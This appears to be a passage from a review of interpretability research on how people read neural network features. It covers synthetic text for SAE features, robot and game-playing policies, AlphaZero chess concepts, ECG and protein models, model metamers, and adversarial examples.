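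For one neuron, the program produced "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m", with an activation of 3.0 and an H of 4.1. A less fluent text, "naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m", had a higher activation of 4.5 but an H of 7.1. A person can read either text in seconds and still have little idea what the neuron responds to.

The method worked better for a neuron that responds to phrases introducing examples. The program found "for example", the Spanish "ejemplo", the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which would rarely appear in a dataset. Such phrases caused almost all activations above 5, but below that level many unrelated texts also activated the neuron. The strongest synthetic texts therefore gave as incomplete a picture as top dataset examples do.

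Graham and colleagues tested this method on 205 SAE features. For 95% of them, it produced reasonably fluent texts that activated the feature more than the strongest dataset examples did. The dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but synthetic texts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it even more. Someone who had read only the dataset examples would have described the feature too narrowly.

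Fluency may matter less to people than expected. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, including one of the researchers, to score synthetic texts for 60 features from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). For texts produced without a fluency penalty, ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). Adding a penalty made no clear difference. ADAPT, which starts from words to which the model assigns high probability, received significantly higher ratings. However, the raters had already seen a description of each feature and its top examples, so they were judging whether a text fit a known feature, which is easier than discovering the feature from the text.

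A newer approach trains a language model to write the text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a direction and rewards it for text that produces activity pointing the same way. Sets of eight texts activated 89% of the SAE features held out of training, and for 30% they produced stronger activation than any dataset example. The texts were about as fluent as ordinary writing.

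This largely solves the problem of gibberish, but it doesn't ensure that the texts explain a feature well. An automated system wrote worse descriptions of SAE features from these texts than from dataset passages, perhaps partly because the synthetic texts were less varied. People likewise did better with photographs than with synthetic images. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used language models as judges, so their results don't show how much a person would learn from the texts.

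### What 455 people preferred

Few studies have compared explanations across several modalities. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) compared explanations for images, text, audio and heart signals. They trained separate networks to recognize objects in photographs, classify tweets as positive or negative, recognize spoken keywords, and classify heartbeats. The explanations were for the networks' answers, not individual features.

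For each question, participants saw an input, the network's answer and two explanations, and chose the better explanation. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After removing careless responses, they kept 4,970 responses from 455 people.

One kind of explanation showed the training examples that produced the most similar activity near the end of the network. The other five marked parts of the input. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each part contributed to the answer, Anchor identifies parts that are enough to produce that answer, and saliency maps and Grad-CAM++ create heat maps from gradients. The table shows how often people chose each explanation when it was one of the two options.

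| Explanation | Images | Text | Audio | Heart signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | Not tested | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | Not tested | 48.1% | 42.0% |

People strongly preferred examples for everything except text, where they preferred LIME's highlighted words. Words are convenient to highlight because each already has a meaning, whereas a program has to decide how to divide a photograph into parts. The examples were also weaker for text. Jeyakumar and colleagues note that the most similar tweets could seem unrelated to the one being classified, while the examples for audio and heart signals were often strikingly similar. People may therefore have preferred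 highlighting for text as much because the examples were poor as because the highlighting was good.

The study doesn't show how well people can interpret sounds or sensor signals without a visual display, because it presented both largely as plots. Heart signals appeared only as plots. For audio, participants watched a video in which a bar moved across the waveform while the recording played, so the results can't separate listening from looking. The recordings were also single spoken words, which are much easier to recognize than most sounds.

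The study also measured which explanations people preferred, not what they understood. Jeyakumar and colleagues didn't expect most participants to know enough about heart signals to judge the network's answers, so their attention checks for that task supplied the correct label. Yet participants chose the examples 84.8% of the time. They could see that two heartbeats looked alike without knowing how a normal heartbeat differs from an abnormal one.

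People may even have rejected some faithful explanations. The heat maps sometimes marked silence in a recording or flat stretches between heartbeats, and the researchers think this made them less appealing. If the network did rely on those parts, these heat maps were more informative than the explanations people preferred. To measure understanding, the researchers could have asked participants to predict how the network would classify new heartbeats, including some it got wrong.

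## How do people interpret features of actions, sensor signals and proteins?

A robot's motor commands, a heart recording and a protein sequence are long lists of numbers or letters, and most people learn nothing from looking at them. Researchers therefore show something else in their place, and who can read it depends on the type of data.

| Data | What researchers show | Who can read it | How they check the reading |
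|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a game or by a robot | Video of the behavior beside the feature's activation | Almost anyone | Change the feature or the scene and run the model again |
| Chess strategy | Positions and the moves the model prefers | Strong players | Ask players to find moves in new positions |
| Heart and brain signals | Traces or frequency spectra | Clinicians | Compare with clinical labels |
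| Proteins and DNA | Database entries and folded structures | Biologists | Compare with annotations, then experiment |

### A game-playing agent, frame by frame

A model that chooses actions is called a *policy*, and its features often concern what happens over time. A still picture of a half-closed gripper doesn't show whether the gripper is opening or closing, so an activating example has to include the moments before and after.

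*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made this easier by studying a policy without memory. The policy plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin, and chooses each action from one small image. Two gray squares in the corner of the image encode the character's speed, so a single frame contains information about motion.

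Feature visualization produced only featureless clouds of color, whatever the researchers tried. Patches cut from real games worked better and let them label many features, for example as "coin" or "left edge of box". They also found the strongest example separately for each position on the screen, which showed that one feature responded both to coins and to the corner square that turns white when the character moves right at full speed.

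They also built a video player that overlays a relevance map on every frame, showing which objects raised or lowered the model's estimated chance of reaching the coin. The agent failed about one level in 200, and the video usually showed why. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory of the saw, drifted into it. In another, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. A person watching at normal speed would probably miss it. The researchers found such moments by searching for actions that turned out much better or worse than the model's estimates implied.

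To test a label, they removed the feature's direction v from the layer's activity a:

a′ = a − (a · v / ‖v‖²) v

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed 12.76% of 10,000 levels by hitting a saw, up from 0.37%, and its other failures barely changed. But when the researchers made the saws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels that way. The edited agent must have had other ways of detecting saws, so the label "buzzsaw" correctly described only part of the mechanism.

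The share of features that people could interpret depended heavily on the agent's training. On average, two researchers judged 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The raters' eyesight and the display were the same throughout, so the difference probably came from the features. However, the ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

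### Robot features on a timeline

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues note in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that methods for interpreting language models don't carry over easily to vision-language-action models, partly because the latter combine several kinds of input and output. A text feature can make a readable word more likely, but a single motor command means little by itself, and its result may appear only many steps later.

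Some neurons in vision-language-action models still promote words, because these models are built from models trained on images and text. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used those words to assemble groups of "fast" and "slow" neurons. In simulation, activating the fast groups moved the robot's hand 27.73% farther on average than activating the slow ones. Choosing neurons by their words works only for movements that have a common name.

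For other features, a person can line up the activation with a video of the robot. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) labeled SAE features this way. Some features represented basic movements or the meaning of a scene, and others represented particular training episodes the model had memorized. Swann and colleagues add on their project page that fine-tuning on a small dataset increases memorization, while larger datasets favor general features.

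*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses four of their measures: the share of episodes in which a feature is active, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it is. A feature that switches on briefly once in nearly every episode may mark an event such as a grasp. One that stays on throughout one episode and no others is more likely to be a memory of that episode. The paper used these and other measures to train a classifier on features that people had inspected, then applied it to the rest.

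Timing can matter even when it accounts for little of the variation in a model's activity. The robot model π0.5 plans 50 action tokens at once. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, averaged the activity over those tokens before passing it through an SAE. The SAE still explained more than 95% of the variation, but when the robot ran on the SAE's output, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The average did not distinguish approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task. Some other robot models tolerated the averaging.

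In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) match features to events in a robot's movement instead of labeling features one by one. Their program first simplifies the path of the robot's hand into a few straight segments, which usually meet where something happens, such as a grasp or a release. It groups similar moments into events, then looks for features whose activation spikes, rises or falls at those events.

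The program subtracts the average before comparing shapes. If a feature's activations around a grasp are 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, subtracting the average leaves −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1, which is a clear spike. A constant activation, however strong, becomes five zeros and scores zero. The method can miss events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

### What happens when a feature is switched off

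Jin and colleagues tested whether these features matter by setting them to zero, one at a time, while simulated robots carried out tasks. They compared the effects with those of zeroing features that were highly active near events, features that were highly active throughout the task, and randomly chosen features. The table shows how often the robot succeeded, using one layer from the robot model OpenVLA and one from each of two parts of π0.5, another robot model. Those parts are a backbone that processes the images and instruction, and an "action expert" that produces the movements.

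| Feature switched off | OpenVLA | π0.5 backbone | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Changes at events | 48.8% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Highly active near events | 63.8% | 94.7% | 0.2% |
| Highly active throughout | 63.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Random | 68.7% | 95.8% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features that changed at events mattered most, so a feature's timing provided information that its strength alone did not. In the action expert, switching off almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from succeeding. This shows that the feature was necessary but gives little idea of what it represents.

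A change in how the robot performs a task is more informative. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and it still succeeded in all 30 trials. Another feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. Jin and colleagues caution that such features may represent movements shared by many tasks, and that the meaning of individual features remains unclear, so "lift height" may be the wrong label for both. They picked the first feature at random, so finding it didn't depend on their event method.

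### The soup, or the place where the soup was

A clear video can still suggest the wrong label. If a robot puts a can of soup in a basket whenever certain activity occurs in its model, a viewer will probably label that activity "put the soup in the basket". But when Grant and colleagues moved the basket five centimeters, the robot put the soup on the floor. The objects and their positions were correlated in the training videos, so neither watching those videos nor steering a single feature could show whether the model was using the objects or their positions.

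They separated the two by recording activity from late layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, then inserting it while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The robot's movements followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time across 1,968 pairs of episodes. It headed for where the objects had been in the recorded task, although the camera showed a different scene. The effect was weaker in two other models, at 52.1% and 57.0%.

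The result also held on a physical arm. Inserting activity from a block-stacking task made the arm attempt that task in all 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 runs. Without the inserted activity, the arm never performed the wrong task, and with random activity of the same size it did so once in 48 runs. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 runs, even when nothing was there.

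Grant and colleagues conclude that the models learn movements bound to fixed coordinates. The replay shows that "go to this spot" describes the activity in the late layers better than "pick up the toy", but the replay alone doesn't prove that the whole model ignores objects. Late layers in any robot must represent where the hand should go, so a recording from them would contain the old destination even if earlier layers had located the object correctly. Without the inserted activity, the physical arm did reach for the moved object.

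Counterfactual instructions can expose similar mistakes. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Someone who had watched it follow ordinary instructions might have thought it understood them, even though the scene alone was often enough to determine what it did.

### What four chess champions learned from AlphaZero

Chess separates seeing from understanding in a different way, because players can see every piece and study the board for as long as they like. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could still be predicted from AlphaZero's activity. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network. They could predict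 concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from its deeper ones.

Both studies looked for concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people might lack. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a direction v with as few active components as possible for which

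v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ is the activity along a worse one. The direction represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the directions weren't useful. For each concept, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating that concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested whether its choices improved in others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could represent them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

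Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
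|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, out of four. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. But scores can only change by whole puzzles, so these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one data point. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

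In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster could see the bishop, the pawn and the king but didn't recognize that this relation between them mattered. After studying AlphaZero's lines for that concept, the grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

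The chess players apparently learned to use some concepts without having words for them, and even the researchers found it hard to say what the examples of this concept had in common. With music features, by contrast, listeners recognized the shared sound at once and lacked only an established name for it. The chess result suggests that a person can learn a feature from examples, but the players were among the best in the world and still missed more than half of the later puzzles.

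The study had no control group, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. The test on the earlier version of AlphaZero had a control, and training on unrelated positions helped less than training on the concept. Researchers could add this control to the human study by showing some players unrelated AlphaZero positions and then giving everyone the same final puzzles.

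Testing players on new positions is also more informative than asking whether they like an explanation. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) used language models to explain a chess engine's moves without examining the engine's internal activity. Some explanations fit the examples but failed on very similar positions in which the advantage had disappeared. For instance, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true both when the engine's plan worked and when a later mistake ruined it.

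Fifteen titled players compared explanations from two methods, and 60.8% of the time they preferred the one that scored higher on new positions. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, while random choices would agree 50% of the time. So even experts' preferences are a noisy guide to whether an explanation is right.

### Reading a heartbeat

A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, called leads. At 500 measurements per second per lead, a ten-second recording contains 60,000 numbers. A cardiologist can read these numbers when they are plotted as 12 curves, and has names for the parts of each beat. The P wave comes first, then the sharp spikes of the QRS complex, then the T wave as the heart recovers.

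Researchers can use these names to describe a feature. *CADENCE* (2026) trains an SAE on an ECG model and relates each feature to leads and phases of the beat. A researcher could report that a feature responds during the T wave in two neighboring leads, and a cardiologist would know where to look. The model can also generate waveforms, so researchers can connect a feature to a visible change in the trace. If strengthening a feature flattened the T wave, its meaning would be much easier to guess than from a list of activations. But as with realistic feature visualizations, part of the change could come from the network that generates the waveform.

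Brain recordings have no regular beat to read, so clinicians often describe them by the frequency of their rhythms. According to *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), earlier work on brain-signal models translated SAE features into frequency spectra, compared them with clinical categories and tested the effects of steering.

*ECG-InterpBench* applies SAEs to six heart-signal models. It compares the models at the same SAE sizes, since choosing the best size for each could make the comparison unfair. It also tests whether features recur when training starts from a different random point, using random matching as a baseline. It argues that medical explanations need to be evaluated against clinical needs, and that looking plausible isn't enough.

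Tests of such features with clinicians are hard to find. One could show cardiologists several traces that activate a feature, then ask them which new traces also activate it, including some that differ only in the relevant lead or wave. Giving the same task to people without medical training would show how much expertise helps. In the preference study that included heart signals, people without much medical knowledge could match heartbeats by shape. If untrained people did as well as cardiologists on this task, recognizing the feature would require only ordinary vision, and the experts' advantage would be knowing what it meant for the patient.

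Other sensors lack such an established vocabulary. An engineer might see a recurring bump in a pump's vibration data without knowing its cause. Researchers could compare the bump's timing with events such as a valve closing, as Jin and colleagues did with robot movements. They could then trigger the event to see whether the feature responded.

### Looking up a protein feature

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the 20 standard kinds as a letter. A protein language model learns patterns in these sequences, much as a text model learns patterns in sentences. The letters are easy to see and compare, but even most biologists who read a row such as "MKTAYIAKQR" learn very little about what that part of the protein does.

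*InterPLM* (2024) therefore matched SAE features to Swiss-Prot, a database that records what is known about proteins and their parts. In such a comparison, a program checks whether the positions that activate a feature coincide with those that have a particular annotation, such as "zinc-binding site". If a site covers four positions and the feature is active on five, three of them within the site, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and the F1 score is

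F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

An F1 score can undervalue a feature that marks only the start of a long region. If the feature is active on the first of 100 annotated positions and nowhere else, its precision is perfect but its F1 is only 0.02. Counting whether the feature is active anywhere in the region, instead of counting every position, avoids this.

*InterPLM* used Swiss-Prot annotations to interpret up to 2,548 SAE features per layer, but only 46 neurons. A program compared the features and neurons with these annotations, which record the results of biologists' earlier experiments. The researcher therefore only has to read the name of the matching annotation, without having to notice a pattern in the sequences.

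People can see some relationships in a protein's three-dimensional structure that are hard to see in its sequence. Chymotrypsin, a digestive enzyme, cuts other proteins using amino acids at positions 57, 102 and 195. These are three isolated letters in the sequence, but they come together at the site where the enzyme cuts when the chain folds. If a feature were active at all three, coloring them on the folded structure would make the connection visible at once, though a biologist would still need to know what the site does.

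DNA has only four letters and often gives a reader even less to recognize. Researchers can display a feature's activation above a row of known genes and control regions, so a person can compare the positions of bars instead of reading letters. *CADENCE* notes that researchers have also applied SAEs to gene language models and to models of gene activity in single cells, and recovered biologically meaningful features.

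A database match can still be misleading. If a feature responds to one loop that occurs in most members of a protein family, the best available match may be the family's name, which is too broad. With thousands of features and many annotations, some pairs will match by chance, so researchers need to check each match on proteins they didn't use to find it. *InterPLM* found that an SAE could identify amino acids from randomized embeddings, so a match to a single amino acid doesn't show that the protein model learned anything from its training.

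### When the database has no entry

A protein feature with no match in the database may still have biological meaning. The database may be incomplete, or the feature may combine several known patterns or represent something biologists haven't described. It may also be a product of the SAE with no biological meaning. People are unlikely to be able to tell which explanation is right by looking at the sequence for longer.

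*InterPLM* found that some features can reveal missing annotations. If a feature is active on a known binding site in many proteins and on a similar stretch of a protein that lacks the annotation, that protein may have an unrecorded site. This is the easiest case to interpret, because people can still take the feature's name from the database.

*InterPLM* used a language model to describe features that had no matching annotation, and the descriptions were good at predicting which proteins would activate each feature strongly. Such a description can help sort proteins without explaining what the detected pattern does. A biologist could test what it does by altering the amino acids that activate the feature and measuring whether the protein still folds, binds or cuts as before. If the protein lost one specific ability and altering nearby amino acids had no such effect, the biologist would have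 found a function for the pattern without being able to recognize it by eye.

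## Does interpretation fail in human perception or in the features themselves?

When people can't interpret a feature, the cause may be their senses, the rendering or the feature itself. Improving the rendering, training the listener or changing the model should have different effects depending on the cause. In the most direct experiments, people failed in much the same way with synthetic images and synthetic sounds.

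### Six explanations for an unreadable feature

Suppose someone plays nine clips that activate a feature and can't find anything the clips have in common. The table lists six possible reasons and what each predicts.

| Explanation | Better display | Trained listener | Changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rendering | Helps a lot | Helps if people learn to read the rendering | Makes little difference |
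| Differences too fine to perceive | Helps if it magnifies them | Helps up to a point | Helps if the new features respond to larger differences |
| Too much to hold in memory | Helps if people can compare examples directly | Helps slowly | Helps if the new features need shorter clips |
| No word for the pattern | Doesn't help people name it | Helps once someone teaches a name | Helps if the new features match familiar concepts |
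| Several patterns mixed in one feature | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps if it separates the patterns |
| A pattern the senses discard | Helps only if it turns the pattern into something perceptible | Doesn't help | Helps if the model stops using the pattern |

Changing the model is, by itself, a weak test of whether the failure lies in perception or in the features, because it could help under almost any explanation of the failure. If people understand a retrained model better, the old features may have mixed several patterns, or they may have been coherent but too subtle to hear. The result of improving the display is easier to interpret, because the features stay the same.

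### Images and sounds that a network treats as equivalent

A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light, because both produce the same response in the eye. Stimuli that differ physically but can't be distinguished are called *metamers*, and networks have them too. If a layer adds two inputs, (3, 1) and (2, 2) both produce 4, and no later layer can recover which pair was the input.

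Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this to test whether networks ignore the same differences as people. They started from random noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps to minimize

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is a layer's activity for a natural image or sound and A′ is its activity for the synthetic one. They kept a synthetic stimulus only if its activity matched far better than that of random pairs of natural stimuli, and if the model gave it the same label as the original. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognize the result as the same kind of thing.

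In the vision experiments, people saw an image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". In the hearing experiments, they heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time for images and 0.1% for words. The online participants did about as well as people in earlier laboratory tests of the same tasks, who recognized 89% of natural images and 86% of natural speech clips.

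People could recognize metamers made from a network's early layers, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell progressively at later layers, dropping close to chance at the last layers of all ten standard vision models and falling sharply for both speech models. The models still recognized the metamers as well as the natural stimuli. Many of the late-layer images resembled noise, as did the late-layer sounds. People's mistakes on the late-layer images had no consistent pattern, such as regularly mistaking dogs for bears.

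People failed with images as well as audio, which is evidence against the idea that audio models are hard to interpret because hearing is weaker than sight. But the result doesn't show that the two senses are equally limiting, because the tasks had very different numbers of possible answers and the networks differed.

### Changing the picture or changing the network

Feather and colleagues also tried several ways to make the metamers easier to recognize, and the most effective was *adversarial training*. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, usually too slight for people to notice, that makes a model give the wrong answer. Adversarial training adds such changes to the training data while keeping the correct labels.

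| Change | Effect on recognition |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Still near chance at the last layers |
| Training on images with altered textures | No improvement |
| Training with random changes of the same size | Less benefit than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late metamers stayed harder to recognize than natural stimuli |
| Smoothing the synthetic image | Some improvement, but less than from adversarial training |
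| Filtering out fine detail before the network shrinks its internal maps | Large improvement in middle layers, little in the last ones |

Adversarial training also helped with sound, and it helped more when the researchers altered the cochleagram, a spectrogram modeled on the inner ear, than when they altered the waveform.

Of these changes, smoothing is the closest to a better display, because it leaves the network unchanged. It made metamers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, easier to recognize, but they were still far less recognizable than photographs. The smoothed images also tended to match the network's activity less closely, so they were easier to recognize partly because they were less faithful to the network. Poor rendering was therefore part of the problem, but retraining the network improved recognition more than smoothing did.

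The researchers then gave each model's metamers to the other models, which generally failed to recognize those from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of vision models and 144 layers of audio models, other models tended to recognize the same metamers that people did. Forgetting and a lack of words don't affect other networks, so they can't be the main reasons that metamers go unrecognized. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores differences in its own way.

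People might have such quirks too, but no one can read out a brain's activity in enough detail to make metamers for it in the same way. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to a network's training or design greatly reduced its quirks, so a recognition system doesn't need to have them. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) allows for individual differences by proposing that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's. *MAME* instead uses people's own responses to guide a search for human metamers.

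### What metamers reveal about single features

A metamer matches the activity of a whole layer, but interpretability researchers usually study one feature at a time, using natural examples. An unrecognizable metamer shows that the layer is insensitive to something people need for recognition, such as how the parts of a dog fit together. One of that layer's features could still respond to floppy ears, and a person might see this at once from nine photographs.

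A model's features can also fail the test even if human perception uses them. Listeners keep averages over time when they hear rain or applause, yet Feather and colleagues found that sounds matched only on such averages were not recognizable as speech.

Some audio features match human concepts. In *Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks*, Gautam (2026) trained a network only to classify musical genres and found directions in its middle layers that correspond to instruments. Adding the guitar direction made the network more likely to answer "rock-metal", and subtracting it made that answer less likely.

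A later study, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the patterns several networks share are easier to recognize. The researchers matched each synthetic image to several vision models in turn. With groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, classifiers identified 42% of the late metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other models often failed to recognize, so a realistic image isn't necessarily informative. The study measured recognition with classifiers and had no controlled test with people. Classifiers are a reasonable substitute because models' recognition correlated strongly with people's in the earlier experiments, but those experiments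 didn't include images matched to several models.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to graph neural networks, which process data such as social networks. People can't sense a graph directly, so how it is drawn would matter even more.

### Useful patterns that people don't notice

Metamers show what networks ignore and people rely on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the reverse also happens, and that networks rely on patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. Let y be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The feature is useful if

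average of y × f(x) > 0

and it is robust if the average stays above zero when an opponent makes the worst small change to every input. Suppose f averages 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats. If small changes can shift f by only 0.2, the worst-case average is 0.3, so the feature is robust. If they can shift it by 0.8, the worst case is −0.3. The feature is then useful but non-robust.

To test whether a classifier can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed photographs so that an existing classifier gave each one a different label. It might label a photograph of a dog "cat", for example, even though the photograph looked the same to a person. They then trained a new classifier on the changed photographs with these labels, which looked wrong to people, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

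| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the most striking because a learner that relied on what people see would score close to zero. If every dog had the label "cat", for example, it would call new dogs cats. The new classifier must have learned from the small changes.

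Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that methods which make explanations look more natural hide some of what the model uses. The penalties on unnatural inputs in feature visualization have this effect. Their conclusion about explanations is too broad if applied to every feature, since many features respond to things people can see, but it is more convincing for a complete explanation of a model's answer.

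The experiment also doesn't show why people miss these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people's vision may not be sharp enough, or that they may be unable to grasp a pattern spread over the whole image. Magnification would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

### Are the patterns real, and are they invisible?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful these patterns are. They made images containing only robust or only non-robust features and used them to train networks in four ways, three of which don't use labels. They then compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on ordinary images. In the worst of the four cases, networks trained on robust features kept 79% of that accuracy on CIFAR-10, and those trained on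 non-robust features kept 31%. On a harder dataset, the figures were 67% and 13%. Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. If so, a person who can't see them is missing a quirk of that training more than information about the objects in the images.

Superposition offers another explanation, because activating one feature slightly activates others whose directions overlap with it. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps with 100 unrelated features by 0.1 each. Raising each of those by only 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to "cat". A picture of all these changes would look like noise, even if a person could recognize each of the 100 features alone.

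*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, SAEs reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, as expected if those versions had less superposition. This evidence is indirect because Gorton and Lewis can't directly control superposition in a real network. They suggest that the mislabeled images in the 2019 experiment taught the new classifier about cats because the changes to the images contained combinations of useful features.

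In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in small networks to calculate which input change should fool each network most. A standard attack found very similar changes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't necessary for it, so their account is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones and may be more interpretable than they look.

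People may also perceive more of these patterns than they realize. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often guess which label a machine will give an image made to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people and machines agree only weakly. People seemed to make educated guesses from color and the few available answers, and agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for such factors. Offering only a few answers can overstate how much people understand, as it can in the forced-choice tests of image features.

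In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues avoided much of this problem by showing people two altered versions of the same picture and asking, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one experiment, neither version showed a cat. One contained a change that made networks more likely to answer "cat", and the other contained the mirror image of that change. The 396 participants had unlimited viewing time, and they chose the first version about 6 percentage points more often than chance. The visual system therefore doesn't completely discard these patterns, but they affect people far less than they affect networks.

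### Teaching people to see finer differences

If people perceive a pattern only weakly, magnifying it should help. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used an adversarially trained network to exaggerate whatever made an image typical of its category. For instance, it enlarged the wing spots on one kind of moth. These changes made people more accurate with familiar animals, while ordinary adjustments to lighting and contrast did not.

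The researchers then taught beginners to classify moths, skin lesions and colon tissue. One group began with easy, exaggerated images and gradually moved to harder, less altered ones, while a control group saw ordinary images in random order. On new, unaltered images, the first group's accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than the control group's. For example, guessing among four kinds of moth gives 25% accuracy, so if the control group scored 45%, or 20 points above chance, a 50% gain would put the first group at 55%. The first group also finished training 20% to 23% sooner.

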